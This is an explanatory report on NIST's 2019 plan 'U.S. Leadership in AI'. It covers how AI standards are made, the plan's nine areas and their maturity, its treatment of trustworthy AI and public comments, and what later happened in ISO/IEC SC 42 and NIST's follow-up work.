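# NIST's 2019 plan "U.S. Leadership in AI": its priorities and recommendations

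## Why the plan was written and how AI standards are made

NIST's *U.S. Leadership in AI* (2019) is a plan for how U.S. federal agencies should take part in writing technical standards for artificial intelligence (AI). NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the national measurement institute, part of the Department of Commerce, and has no power to regulate. Elham Tabassi, Lisa Carnahan, Michael Hogan and Matthew Heyman wrote the plan, and NIST submitted it on 9 August 2019 in response to a presidential order. The plan's central request is that the federal government "commit to deeper, consistent, long-term engagement" in making AI standards. It develops this request through nine areas for standards work and four recommendations.

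The U.S. government does not write most of the standards it relies on, and it does not cast the country's vote in the main international standards bodies. How much the modest-sounding plan asks for depends on these facts, which outsiders seldom know.

### The executive order

President Donald Trump signed the Trump administration's *Executive Order 13859* (2019) on 11 February 2019. It launched the American AI Initiative, a government-wide strategy with five guiding principles. Under one of them the United States had to "drive development of appropriate technical standards", so that new AI industries could form and existing industries could adopt the technology. A later clause set the aims more exactly. Standards should minimise vulnerability to attack by malicious actors and reflect federal priorities for innovation, public trust and public confidence, and the United States should develop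 international standards to promote and protect those priorities. (NIST quoted this clause in the plan's summary with the words about attacks cut out. They reappear in an appendix.)

The instruction to NIST appears in the order's section on regulating AI. There, the president also told the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and rules, to advise agencies on regulatory and non-regulatory approaches to AI and on ways to reduce barriers to its use. This placement suggests that the administration saw standards as part of its regulatory policy, and perhaps as a partial substitute for new rules.

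NIST had 180 days. The order required the plan to cover three things:

1. the federal government's priority needs for standardisation in the development and deployment of AI systems;
2. the standards bodies in which agencies should seek membership, with the goal of establishing or supporting U.S. technical leadership;
3. the opportunities for U.S. leadership in AI standardisation, and the challenges to it.

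NIST answered the first with its nine areas. For the second, it listed many bodies but declined to prioritize any. Its answer to the third is an argument about international competition, which is hard to follow without knowing roughly how standards are made.

### What a standard is and who writes one

NIST defines a technical standard as a document that sets out rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use, established by consensus and approved by a recognised body. The definition comes from a 2004 guide by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). NIST also calls this a "documentary" standard, which distinguishes it from the physical references that a measurement institute keeps. A standard may specify the meaning of a term, a data format, a test method or a required level of performance.

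An example NIST borrowed from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, shows why standards matter. If the law requires transparency in a process such as judicial decision-making, nobody can objectively check whether an AI system complies, or whether it does better than a similar one, until someone has defined algorithmic transparency and found a way to measure it.

Standards developing organizations, or SDOs, write and publish standards. They include ISO, IEC, the engineers' institute IEEE, and ASTM International, which has committees on drones and driverless industrial vehicles. Horizontal standards apply across sectors, while vertical standards serve one sector, such as health care or transport. SDOs often compete to set standards in the same areas of information technology, and NIST credits that competition with pushing them to streamline their procedures.

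In the United States private bodies lead this work. Their typical product is a voluntary consensus standard, and the Office of Management and Budget's *OMB Circular A-119* (2016), which governs how agencies deal with standards, lists five attributes that the process behind one must have:

- openness to interested parties;
- balance, so that no single interest dominates;
- due process, including time to review drafts and a fair way to resolve conflicting views;
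- a route for procedural appeals;
- consensus, which means general agreement and not necessarily unanimity.

The circular also excludes some things that people loosely call standards, such as institutional codes of ethics, so a company's published AI principles would not qualify.

A voluntary standard becomes binding when a regulator writes it into a rule or a buyer writes it into a contract, and federal agencies do both. Agencies also tell standards committees what they need and lend them technical experts. The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 put into law an existing Office of Management and Budget (OMB) policy that favored voluntary consensus standards. Agencies must use these instead of government-written standards unless doing so would be unlawful or impractical. The exception for impracticality covers a standard that would not meet the agency's needs or would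 be more burdensome than another. An agency that writes its own standard instead must report its reasons to OMB through NIST.

OMB's reasons for the preference are mostly economic. The government saves the cost of writing its own standards, pays less for what it buys and draws on private expertise. In 2019, however, agencies had few AI standards to cite in several areas. Where no suitable standard exists, the circular allows an agency to use some other standard, write its own or ask an SDO to develop one. An agency that wants a private standard to fit its needs therefore benefits from having people on the committee while the standard is still a draft. Such participation is what "engagement" in the plan means in practice, and its value explains why NIST singles out the early stage of a project, when the members settle its scope and leadership.

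NIST acknowledges that a standard can be written too early or too late. Members who write one too early may standardize a technology they do not yet understand and hinder the development of something better. If they wait too long, firms already in the market will have built their infrastructure, and the standard cannot gain acceptance.

### SC 42 and the American vote

The international committee that matters most to the plan is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, or SC 42. JTC 1 is the joint committee of ISO and IEC on information technology, and SC 42 is its subcommittee on artificial intelligence. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), JTC 1 created SC 42 at a meeting in Vladivostok in 2017 (October, by NIST's account), and the subcommittee first met in April 2018. It runs JTC 1's own programme of AI standards and guides other ISO and IEC committees whose products use AI. When NIST wrote the plan, SC 42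 had published three documents, all about big data, and had ten more in progress, including a vocabulary for AI, an overview of trustworthiness and a standard on risk management.

Each country takes part in ISO through one national member. The American member is the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private non-profit organisation that also belongs to IEC through the U.S. National Committee. For each ISO committee in which the United States takes an active part, ANSI accredits a technical advisory group that works out the American position. ANSI's *International Procedures* (2025) lists federal agencies among the parties with a claim to be heard, along with state and local government entities, companies based in the United States, American branches of foreign companies, citizens and permanent residents.

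The advisory group for SC 42 is part of INCITS, an American standards body for information technology. The roster in INCITS's *Artificial Intelligence* includes IBM, Intel, Microsoft and Nvidia, along with Lockheed Martin, the health-care company Kaiser Permanente and Mitsubishi Electric's research laboratories. INCITS's *AI*, a page from about 2024, names officers from CertientAI, Google, Accenture and Microsoft.

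Before an international meeting, the advisory group agrees its positions, and the head of the delegation then casts the single American vote. According to ANSI's *Guide for U.S. Delegates to ISO and IEC Meetings*, delegates represent ANSI, and their employers pay for them to take part. The cost is one reason the plan's request for long-term commitment has substance, since an agency that wants a say has to pay for staff time over the years that a standard takes. Delegates are supposed to win on technical merit, and ANSI warns them against certain other arguments, including the claim that the United States is the most technologically advanced country in the world.

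### The case for taking part abroad

NIST gives three reasons for an American role in international standards. First, it argues that a common set of AI standards keeps markets open, because firms can compete across borders and governments have fewer excuses for trade barriers. Second, some governments, which NIST does not name, manage standards work centrally and use it to support domestic industry, "sometimes at the expense of a competitive, open marketplace". Third, standards written without enough American involvement may exclude or disadvantage U.S. companies and government agencies.

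NIST leaves mostly unexplained how a voluntary standard could exclude anyone, but the other sources explain it. ANSI says that countries often base their inspection, approval and certification systems on international standards, even where they do not adopt the texts outright. An American firm whose product does not meet the standard may then fail to win approval abroad. International standards can also affect federal agencies, because American trade law requires them to consider those standards and, where appropriate, to base their own on them. An agency that did not take part in the committee could therefore end up working from a standard it did not help write.

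The argument is sound but limited, and NIST gives no example of an AI standard that had already done such harm, partly because so few existed. The United States also already had a role in SC 42. An American, Wael William Diab, had chaired the subcommittee from the start, and ANSI supplied the committee manager, though NIST's description of the subcommittee doesn't mention this. ISO still lists ANSI as the secretariat and Diab as chair until the end of 2027.

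The United States had a weaker position among project editors, who look after the text of each standard. NIST counts this job among the ways of leading. In October 2020, a year after the plan, SC 42 reappointed editors for eleven projects. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1's records, four projects had British editors, two had German editors and two had French editors, while India, Japan and China had one each. None had an American editor. Any worry about who drafts the standards therefore had some basis, although the record does not show whether American experts had wanted the posts. China also had limited influence at this level, with one editor and the leadership of one working group.

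NIST objects to governments that steer standards for national advantage, yet it also wants Washington to be "purpose-driven" and to champion American priorities around the world. The plan tries to resolve this tension by giving the private sector a leading role. It says that federal engagement is necessary but not sufficient, and that companies and universities must lead too. It also says agencies should favour efforts whose results do not discriminate or lock in particular products. Foreign delegates may not see the difference between this approach and the steering NIST objects to. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *NIST’s Plan for Federal AI Standards Points to Industry Involvement* (2019), said the plan gave industry an opportunity to lead on standards for matters such as bias and explainability, and advised companies to expect government requests for technical experts.

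### How NIST drafted the plan

NIST published a request for information on 1 May 2019, asking for views on eighteen topics. Several parties complained that they could not meet the deadline, so NIST moved it from 31 May to 10 June. It received 97 responses, including a coordinated one from ANSI on behalf of its members.

On 30 May, before the comment period closed, NIST held a workshop at its campus in Gaithersburg, Maryland. More than 400 people took part, about 215 in the room and 210 by webcast. The panellists came from Microsoft, Nvidia, IBM, the Center for Data Innovation, the White House and the federal transport and health departments. People from universities and non-profits were in the audience, but the agenda lists no panellist from a university or a consumer group.

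NIST published a draft on 2 July, about three weeks after responses were due. More than 40 organisations in industry, academia and government commented on it, according to NIST's 12 August press release announcing the final text, *Plan Outlines Priorities for Federal Agency Engagement in AI Standards Development*. NIST had submitted the final text one day before its deadline.

Two of the eighteen topics bear directly on the plan's argument. NIST asked whether the government's existing approach, in which the private sector leads, was adequate, and the final plan keeps that approach. NIST also asked where the United States was ahead in AI standards and where it was lagging. The final plan explains why American leadership was worth having but does not assess how much of it the country had in 2019.

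## The nine areas for AI standards and how mature each was

To assess how mature AI standards were in 2019, NIST sorted them into nine areas and marked in a table whether each area had any approved standards yet. In the text after the table, it separated the areas that were "more primed for standards development" from those still in a formative stage. The table and the text seem to conflict on risk management and safety.

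| Area | What it covers | Status in NIST's table | NIST's view of readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts and terminology | Shared vocabulary for AI | Available; being developed | More ready |
| Data and knowledge | Analysis, exchange, quality, accessibility and privacy of data; formal languages for representing knowledge | Available; being developed | More ready for data; no view on knowledge |
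| Human interactions | Usability and accessibility | Available; being developed | More ready |
| Metrics | Quantities for measuring AI systems | Available; being developed | More ready |
| Networking | Communication between systems; the example is a 2013 guide to wireless links for vehicles | Available; being developed | More ready |
| Performance testing and reporting | Tests of a technology, a prototype or a system in operation | Available; being developed | More ready |
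| Safety | No definition or example | Available; being developed | Formative |
| Risk management | No definition; the example is an information security standard | Available; being developed | Formative |
| Trustworthiness | Properties such as accuracy, explainability and security | Being developed only | Formative for some properties, including explainability and security |

The areas overlap. Safety, for instance, is both an area and one of the properties that NIST counts under trustworthiness. NIST also rated sector-specific standards as more ready. It left out the mathematical foundations of AI, reasoning that work consisting mainly of proving theorems does not lend itself to standardization.

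### What "available" meant

NIST labeled an area "available" if a standards development organization had approved some standards in it, even if those standards were insufficient or did not concern AI. The other label, "being developed", also covered areas where somebody still had to start a project. NIST gave that label to all nine areas, so it does not help to tell them apart.

NIST's table marks risk management as an area with standards available. Its example is ISO/IEC 27005, a 2018 standard on managing risks to information security. An organisation that runs an AI system faces such risks, since someone may steal its data or tamper with it. But a lending model can turn down good applicants, and a driving system can fail in unfamiliar weather, without any breach of information security. SC 42's project on the risks of AI itself, numbered 23894, had barely begun. A page after the table,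 NIST called standardization in this area formative. Both descriptions were correct, but an official who read only the table would have wrongly concluded that standards for the risks of AI itself were already available.

Other areas also drew on older documents. NIST took definitions of AI for its glossary from SC 42's working draft and from a 2002 American dictionary of information technology. It counted such documents deliberately, because it wanted committees to consider existing standards on data formats, testing methods, transfer protocols, cybersecurity and privacy before they started new ones. This is sensible advice, but including older documents makes the table a poor guide to how much SDOs had written about AI.

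NIST did not apply its generous rule evenly. It counted an information security standard towards AI risk management, so similar standards should seemingly count towards trustworthiness, which includes security. Yet trustworthiness was the only area with nothing available. NIST probably left it blank because standards bodies, by NIST's account, were only beginning to consider trustworthiness as a whole.

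### Too early or too late

The sorting makes more sense given NIST's warning that a standard can come too early, before people understand the technology, or too late to displace what firms have already built. NIST recommends regular review and updating, which can correct a standard that came too early, but it offers no comparable remedy for one that came too late.

Explainability, the ability to account for how a system reached its output, is the clearest case for waiting to standardize. If a committee had required one particular method of explanation in 2019, vendors would have built it in and agencies might have put it in contracts before anyone had established how much such methods help the people who receive the explanations. This gap remained five years later. NIST's *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024), a successor to the 2019 plan, places explainability in the lowest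 of its three tiers of readiness.

The argument is less helpful for most other areas, because it implies that each standard has a right moment but doesn't explain how to recognise it. In 2019, NIST published no test for sorting the areas by maturity. In 2024 it used four criteria: a well-defined need, a benefit from international involvement, a benefit from prompt delivery, and enough underlying science. NIST acknowledged that it had applied them only qualitatively and that the field would benefit from a more rigorous way to judge readiness.

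Setting standards late also looks less risky for AI than for some other technologies. Telephones cannot connect without a shared protocol, so a firm whose protocol spreads first gains a hold on the market. AI systems, as NIST observed in 2024, often work without standardized interfaces, and AI standards have tended to follow technologies that were already spreading. An established firm can adopt a new vocabulary or test method without replacing its product. In networking, where established firms could matter most, well-maintained standards already existed in 2019. The more likely problem for AI is that the technology changes before a standard is finished. NIST added this risk in 2024 and warned that existing procedures may well have difficulty keeping up. As a compromise, it suggested technical reports and guidelines, which committees can finish sooner because they prescribe less.

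The 2024 tiers are a partial check on the 2019 sorting. Terminology and data were still among the ready topics, and risk management had moved up from the formative group to join them. Testing was only partly ready, because NIST wanted more research on how to evaluate a system's effects on people in realistic settings. Work on how people and AI systems make decisions together was in the lowest tier. The 2019 area of human interactions was about usability and accessibility, a somewhat different subject, so its apparent fall may partly reflect a change of topic.

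### Standards-related tools and the example of TREC

The president had asked for a plan covering "related tools" as well as standards. If a standard requires a system to be accurate, a tester needs a measure of accuracy, some data and a procedure. NIST lists eight kinds of tool:

- data sets in standardized formats, with descriptions of who may use the data and under what restrictions;
- tools for representing knowledge, so that different systems interpret it consistently;
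- documented use cases, including the practical effects on the people concerned;
- testing methods, for use during training, at roll-out, in operation and whenever somebody gives a system a new purpose;
- metrics for performance, trustworthiness, complexity, risk and uncertainty;
- benchmarks, evaluations and challenge problems, which give developers a common task;
- testbeds, where researchers can experiment with real operational data;
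- auditing tools, which record events so that an investigator can compare what a system did with what its developers predicted.

NIST's leading example is its own Text Retrieval Conference, or TREC, which it started in 1992 to evaluate methods of searching large collections of text. TREC gives researchers a shared set of documents and search requests, along with judgments of which documents are relevant, so that they can compare search systems fairly. More than 250 groups from universities and companies had taken part by 2019.

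TREC also helped to establish the field's measures. Precision is the share of retrieved documents that are relevant, and recall is the share of all relevant documents that the system retrieved. If a collection holds 12 relevant documents and a system returns 10, of which 6 are relevant, its precision is 60 percent and its recall is 50 percent. Returning more documents can raise a system's recall but usually lowers its precision, so a group that reported only one number could make a poor system look good. Mean average precision reflects both. For each request, the tester calculates the precision at the rank of each relevant document, counts zero for any the system missed, and averages the results. The system's score is the average of these figures over all requests.

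NIST reports that TREC's data are credited with reviving research on information retrieval, and cites a 2005 book edited by two of TREC's own organisers and a 2010 economic study. The data helped because researchers in different places could compare results directly and drop the methods that did worse. The measures spread because people found them useful, without a standards committee voting on them. Most of the other metrics on NIST's list came from companies and academic competitions in the same way, so it is hard to tell which approved standards NIST had in mind when it marked metrics as available.

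In another of its examples, NIST developed tests of what emergency response robots can do. Buyers use the results to compare models, and an ASTM committee was turning the test methods into formal standards. NIST acknowledged that each such effort served a single domain and that AI needed tests and benchmarks across many more.

In 2024 NIST put shared test data a tier below testing methods, because people must agree on what to test before they can choose the data. The example of TREC suggests that a common data set can help people reach that agreement, at least for a task as well defined as search.

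### From drafts to published standards

SC 42 had three published documents in 2019, six by December 2020 according to ISO, and 28 by June 2024 according to NIST. In June 2026, ISO listed 43 published documents and 49 under development. These totals include technical reports, which give an overview of a subject and set no requirements.

NIST was right that terminology was ready for a standard. The terminology draft became ISO/IEC 22989 in July 2022, and other committees can use its vocabulary in writing their own standards (ISO/IEC, *Information technology*, 2022). But the standard had no entry for generative AI, and it fell behind within months, when OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. A draft amendment from ISO/IEC (2025) would add that entry, along with a definition of "AI model". Voting on the draft closed on 18 November 2025, according to ISO/IEC, but the amendment was still unpublished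 in June 2026. By then SC 42 had also started a second amendment, dated to October 2025 on a project page from DIN, the German standards institute (*Information technology*).

The risk management draft became ISO/IEC 23894 in 2023, with "guidance on" added to its title. Any organisation can adapt the guidance to its own situation (ISO/IEC, 2023). By contrast, ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an organisation's management system, meaning the policies, objectives and processes through which it governs its AI. An auditor can check whether a company has a process for assessing risk, but the standard does not examine the details of particular AI applications (ISO, 2023), so compliance does not show that any one model is accurate or safe. SC 42 has since published requirements for the bodies that audit and certify these management systems. European standards bodies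 have also adopted ISO/IEC 42001, and the Slovenian edition, SIST's *Information technology* (2026), appeared in May 2026.

Risk management was formative in 2019 and had an international standard within four years. Measurement, which NIST had thought readier, advanced more slowly. In June 2024, by NIST's count, only 3 of SC 42's 28 published projects and 4 of the 33 in progress focused on measurement, and none dealt with measuring the effects on society of AI systems in use. This is probably because a committee can agree on how a company should organise its work without agreeing on how to measure a model. In 2019 NIST had told agencies to prefer performance-based standards, which specify a result and leave the method open. Such standards need a way to measure the result, and where none exists, a committee may only be able to write a standard for processes.

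Standards for testing AI have begun to catch up. SC 42 has published an overview of testing AI systems and is extending an earlier document on classification (sorting items into categories) to cover other tasks, such as recommendation. Methods for evaluating language systems are still in draft. Work on red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, was at stage 20 in June 2026, as was a project on the quality of generative systems that answer written prompts. ISO's *International harmonized stage codes* defines stage 20 as the preparatory stage, which comes right after a new project is approved.

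### Which areas still lack settled standards

Data is now one of the areas with the most standards. SC 42 has published a six-part series on data quality, covering measures, management requirements, processes and governance. Chinese officials claim a large part in such work. People's Daily's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) takes its total from a government briefing and counts 29 of the standards as foundational, on subjects that include data governance and trustworthiness. The total seems to include unfinished work, since 付's (2026) account of the briefing, *我国牵头研制29项人工智能基础共性国际标准*, mentions a smart-city standard that has only just been approved as a project. In the same account, an official of China's electronics standards institute says that EU bodies, which the article does not name, have adopted the fourth part of the data quality series as a reference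 for assessing compliance.

The trustworthiness area, previously empty, now has published documents in SC 42's catalogue on bias, transparency, explainability and the robustness of neural networks. Projects on reliability, resilience and uncertainty were still at the preparatory stage in June 2026. The catalogue has no standard specifically for networking, and NIST did not make networking a priority in 2024, though it left open the possibility that common ways to connect to AI models would be needed later.

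Safety remains less settled. SC 42's published document on functional safety, the part of safety that depends on equipment doing its job correctly, is a technical report. It describes risk factors and available methods for using AI inside a safety function, or for using conventional safeguards around an AI system (ISO/IEC, 2024). A three-part successor is meant to contain requirements, but all three parts were still committee drafts in June 2026, and the vote on the third had closed only in April, according to ISO/IEC. ISO published a document for one industry sooner, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). This fits NIST's view in 2019 that standards for particular sectors were more ready than general standards on safety.

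NIST had also rated human interactions as more ready, but the area still had important gaps. Guidance on human oversight, which ISO/IEC defines as human control and monitoring of AI systems, was in its final draft in June 2026. Projects on how people and machines should work as a team had only reached the preparatory stage. Incident reporting was no further along, although NIST had put incident response in its top tier two years earlier.

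In Europe, legislation has made late standards a problem in a way that NIST did not discuss in 2019. The European Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to deliver standards supporting the EU's AI Act, including on record keeping, by April 2025. The international standard on AI system logging, which covers the records a system keeps of its own operation, reached its final draft only in spring 2026. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, noted that neither this standard nor its European counterpart was final that June. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025) lists June 2027 as the publication date for the European edition of the logging standard, more than two years after the Commission's deadline.

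## What the plan meant by trustworthy AI

NIST listed properties of trustworthiness but did not define the term, and trustworthiness was the only one of the nine areas with no approved standards. NIST wrote that standards for trustworthiness cover accuracy, explainability, resiliency, safety, reliability, objectivity and security. A text box near the front of the plan lists the same seven properties and adds accountability.

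NIST did not define the properties either. Engineers usually call a system reliable if it keeps doing its job over time, and resilient if it withstands disruption or recovers from it, but objectivity has no such settled meaning. The plan also doesn't specify how much of each property a system needs or what to do when two of them conflict. For example, a bank might make more accurate lending decisions with a model whose reasoning nobody can follow, and the plan gives no guidance on whether to prefer accuracy or explainability. In its comments on the draft, Intel (2019) raised the related problem that nobody yet had a good way to combine risks to privacy, security and safety, and said researchers would have to develop one.

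NIST's stated reason for caring about trust is largely economic. It called more trust in AI systems "a key element in accelerating their adoption", which it expected to bring growth and useful innovation. But people's trust in a system may not match its trustworthiness. They may rely on one that is often wrong or refuse to use one that works well. NIST proposed to address this through measurement. It wrote that people had only a limited ability to analyse the decisions of AI systems and measure their trustworthiness, and that standards, tools and risk management could help. NIST seems to have assumed that buyers who can check a system will trust it as much as it deserves.

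### How the list changed after the draft

In a text box in the July draft, NIST listed accuracy, reliability, robustness, security, explainability, safety and privacy as characteristics of trustworthy AI, and said there was still much discussion about which ones to include. In the final version, NIST removed that statement, dropped robustness and privacy from the list, and added resiliency, objectivity and accountability.

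Some of these changes reconciled two lists in the draft. A footnote already had its own list, which included resiliency but not robustness or privacy. NIST changed the text box to match the footnote, then added objectivity to both lists and accountability only to the box.

The final plan still mentioned robustness, which usually means that a system keeps performing well when conditions change. In many places where the draft had "trustworthy", NIST now wrote "reliable, robust, and trustworthy", the phrase in the president's order. Read literally, the phrase treats robustness as separate from trustworthiness and counts reliability twice, since reliability is also on the plan's list of trustworthy attributes. But one recommendation refers to "reliability, robustness, and other trustworthy attributes", which makes robustness part of trustworthiness again, so the plan does not settle how the two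 are related.

Privacy remained only in a second table, after the table of the nine areas. The other two rows in that table were governance, and societal and ethical considerations. NIST marked governance and privacy as having some standards available, and societal and ethical considerations as having none yet. The draft had also listed privacy in this table, but NIST changed the heading from "additional" standards to "non-technical standards to inform policy decisions".

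Microsoft's *Comment Template for Draft Plan for Federal Engagement in Developing Technical Standards* (2019), submitted on a form NIST supplied, probably influenced the new heading. Microsoft warned that engineering standards could extend into subjects they did not suit, and it asked for a clearer line between engineering practice and social or ethical questions. It also asked NIST to mark governance standards as available. NIST did so and explained the change in nearly the same words Microsoft had used.

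"Non-technical" is a poor description of privacy. One of NIST's own examples is an ISO/IEC framework for privacy architecture, part of a series on security techniques, and the data area among the nine also includes privacy. Intel called privacy a significant component of trustworthiness but advised against separate metrics for privacy risks, because they would be hard to combine with measures of security and safety, and NIST removed privacy from its list of trustworthy properties to measure. IBM (2019) wanted any new privacy standards for AI to build on the Privacy Framework that NIST was then preparing, and NIST added a footnote to that effect. These comments don't explain why NIST also removed privacy from the text box, and NIST gave no reason. An official who used either final list as a checklist would not have been prompted to ask what a system did with personal data.

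### Ethics and the three points of consensus

NIST reported broad agreement that AI standards must take societal and ethical considerations into account. But it said it was unclear how to include them, or whether the science was good enough yet to support such provisions. It also said that not every ethical issue can be solved by a technical standard.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (2019), a research group at Georgetown University, supported caution, arguing that the foundations for standards on safety and trustworthiness were far from complete and that more research had to come first. But this argument applies equally to explainability and safety, which NIST called formative and still kept on its list of trustworthy properties. Immature science therefore can't be the whole reason NIST put ethics in a separate table. IEEE had also been running ethics standards projects since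 2016, on subjects such as transparency and algorithmic bias, and NIST listed them in an appendix.

NIST wanted agreement on principles before standards. It pointed to the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which the United States and other member countries had recently adopted. The passage closely follows Intel's proposed text, but Intel asked for consensus on "AI ethics principles" and NIST left out the word "ethics". According to EPIC's *NIST Publishes Plan For AI Technical Standards* (2019), the privacy group had urged the country to adopt both the OECD principles and the Universal Guidelines for AI, because both require AI to protect people's rights. The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association for technology companies, also wanted a federal commitment to work on AI ethics, which NIST did not add. ITI's *Response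 to Draft “Plan for Federal Engagement in Developing Technical Standards”* (2019) gave the commercial reason that inconsistent positions on ethics could hamper development.

It did name three points on which it saw some consensus:

1. The place of ethics in a standard should depend on the type, likelihood, degree and consequence of the risk to humans.
2. Privacy risks vary with the use, the data and the social setting, and any standard on handling personal information should deal with privacy.
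3. Standards should help AI systems to work robustly, securely and safely throughout their life cycles.

The draft had only two points, and the first mentioned just the degree of risk. Intel supplied the fuller wording of the first point and the sentence on how privacy risks vary. SIIA (2019), a trade association for software companies, endorsed both points as drafted, but not everyone did.

NIST also accepted Microsoft's view that specialists in law and ethics should handle legal and ethical questions, since engineers cannot be expected to. But those specialists would need an employer willing to pay for their committee work. In the draft, NIST had wanted room for everyone who desired a seat "regardless of resources". A reviewer in the Department of Homeland Security's comments (DHS, 2019) asked NIST to clarify that it would give some support to people whom industry committees usually leave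 out, but NIST deleted the phrase "regardless of resources".

### The joint comment and the owners of risk

Three research and advocacy groups concerned with the long-term effects of technology made the fullest challenge to NIST's treatment of ethics and risk. The Future of Life Institute, the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity and the Center for the Governance of AI (2019) used NIST's form to make ten requests. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Hadyn Belfield of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence joined them, according to NIST's *Public Comments* (2019), which lists 43 submissions on the draft.

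| Request in the joint comment | What NIST did in the final plan |
|---|---|
| Add a point of consensus on robust, secure and safe systems throughout their life cycles | Added it word for word |
| Include security among the purposes of testing | Added it |
| Add accountability and fairness to the text box | Added accountability only |
| Strike the sentence that leaves it to system owners to decide which risks to accept | Kept the sentence and qualified it |
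| Replace the point that ties ethics to the degree of risk | Kept the point and made it more detailed |
| Acknowledge that work on standards for ethics, governance and privacy was under way | Did not add the sentence |
| Make auditing tools record the broader consequences of using a system | Added gaps between predicted and achieved outcomes instead |
| Ask agencies to buy "safe and trustworthy" products | Did not add the words |
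| Ask agencies to be principled as well as flexible in citing standards | Kept only flexibility |
| List the standards behind each entry in the two tables | Gave some examples in footnotes |

The dispute over system owners matters most because it concerns who is responsible for harm. In the draft, NIST wrote that it was ultimately up to system owners to decide which risks to accept, mitigate or avoid. The joint comment objected that this ignored people outside the decision. A maker of driverless cars, for example, does not choose its risks alone, since regulations and standards already bind it. The privacy office at DHS also wanted to strike the sentence, and proposed requiring owners to comply with the law and document their compliance. But a reviewer at the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the government, called the passage an important caveat, noting that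 agencies tend to treat the most stringent approach as the safest.

NIST compromised in the final plan, which lets owners "and users" decide how much error is acceptable "within existing regulations and policies". The plan's preceding sentences refer to risks to individuals, communities and society at large. The change answers the objection about driverless cars, which existing rules cover to some extent, but it does less where no rule exists. A loan applicant whom a model wrongly rejects is usually neither its owner nor its user, and so has no say in the decision under NIST's wording.

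The joint comment raised a similar concern about the first point of consensus. Tying ethics to the degree of risk could suggest that some AI systems need little or no ethical thought, so the groups wanted ethics in every standards process from the start. They asked NIST to stop presenting the point as a consensus if it would not change the wording. NIST's position is easier to apply, since a committee working on file formats has less reason to consult an ethicist than one working on medical devices. But somebody must first assess the risk, and the tools for assessing ethical risk were poor. Intel, whose wording NIST used, told NIST that there were doubts about their validity, accuracy and bias.

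Fairness is the most surprising omission, because several organizations had raised it. MITRE (2019), a non-profit that runs research centres for the government, asked NIST to add it to both lists, arguing that people must see AI as fair and unbiased. IBM named it among the main dimensions of trustworthy AI. A GSA reviewer noted that the term appeared only once in the draft. Before the draft, the Center for Democracy & Technology (2019), a civil liberties group, had recommended regular audits of whether AI systems were accurate, fair and lawful.

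NIST may have meant objectivity as a substitute for fairness, but the two are different. A lending model can be objective in the sense that it applies one rule to every applicant, yet still reject creditworthy people from one group more often than from another. NIST did ask elsewhere for standards that identify and minimise bias, but it treated this as a matter of ethical sensitivity, not as one of the trustworthy properties. The civil rights office at DHS wanted that passage to mention civil rights and civil liberties, but NIST left them out.

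The joint comment mostly succeeded where it asked for additions that required little commitment. NIST very likely copied the sentence on life cycles, because the wording matches exactly, though the groups themselves traced the idea to the OECD principles and earlier submissions. The evidence for the comment's influence on accountability is weaker, because IBM had proposed an accountability framework, SIIA wanted auditing tools to come first, and the draft already had a heading for such tools. The comment form may also have affected the result, because it required specific replacement text that NIST could use directly. Intel benefited particularly from this, and at least five passages in the final plan closely follow its proposals.

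### What became of the list

Congress soon wrote a different list in the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2021, when it told NIST to develop a voluntary framework for managing the risks of AI, with common definitions for aspects of trustworthiness. The act, as quoted in NIST's *A Report to Congress* of March 2022, names explainability, transparency, safety, privacy, security, robustness, fairness, bias, ethics, validation, verification and interpretability. This list restored privacy and robustness and added fairness. Only three of the eight properties in NIST's text box (explainability, safety and security) appear by name, though Congress also allowed for "other properties". The list is untidy, since bias is a defect and validation and verification are testing activities, but the demand for definitions addressed a gap in the 2019 plan.

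NIST began work on the framework in 2021 by asking the public for information. ITI (2021) replied that September. MITRE, in its reply, repeated the characteristics NIST had proposed, which included privacy and robustness. NIST had also paired explainability with interpretability and replaced objectivity with the mitigation of harmful bias.

NIST published the AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It describes trustworthy AI as valid and reliable, safe, secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable and interpretable, privacy-enhanced, and fair, with harmful bias managed. Accuracy and robustness come under validity and reliability. NIST took several definitions from ISO documents and discussed how the characteristics can conflict, for example when protecting privacy reduces accuracy. The framework's treatment of risk stayed closer to the 2019 plan. It covers harm to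 people and society as well as to organisations, but it does not prescribe how much risk anyone should tolerate.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 challenged part of this vocabulary by telling NIST to revise the framework and remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The instruction does not mention fairness, but fairness is the characteristic most exposed to revision because the framework explains it partly in terms of equity. The Action Plan also says that the government should contract only with developers of large language models whose systems are objective and free from "top-down ideological bias". This would make objectivity, which NIST had dropped as a heading, a condition of federal buying, with a more political meaning than fairness between groups of applicants.

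NIST's recent standards work has focused on testing. NIST has outlined a "zero draft" on testing and evaluating AI systems, a starting text that it plans to submit to a private-sector standards body, and has planned another on documenting models and data for transparency. In early 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation also released draft practices for automated benchmark tests of language models, ExecutiveGov reported. This work relates to the difficulty of measuring whether a system deserves trust, which NIST described as a limitation in the 2019 text box.

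## What agencies were asked to do and what they did

NIST left each agency to decide which AI standards it needed and how much effort to spend on them. The plan sets out a procedure for individual agencies to follow, then makes four recommendations to the government as a whole.

### The procedure for a single agency

NIST divides the procedure into five steps:

1. Identify how AI could further the agency's mission, for example in research, purchasing or regulation.
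2. Learn the laws and policies on using standards and helping to write them, such as OMB Circular A-119.
3. Survey the standards and related tools that exist, and look for gaps.
4. Use existing standards where they are appropriate.
5. Help to develop a standard where none exists, or where the existing ones do not fully meet the agency's needs.

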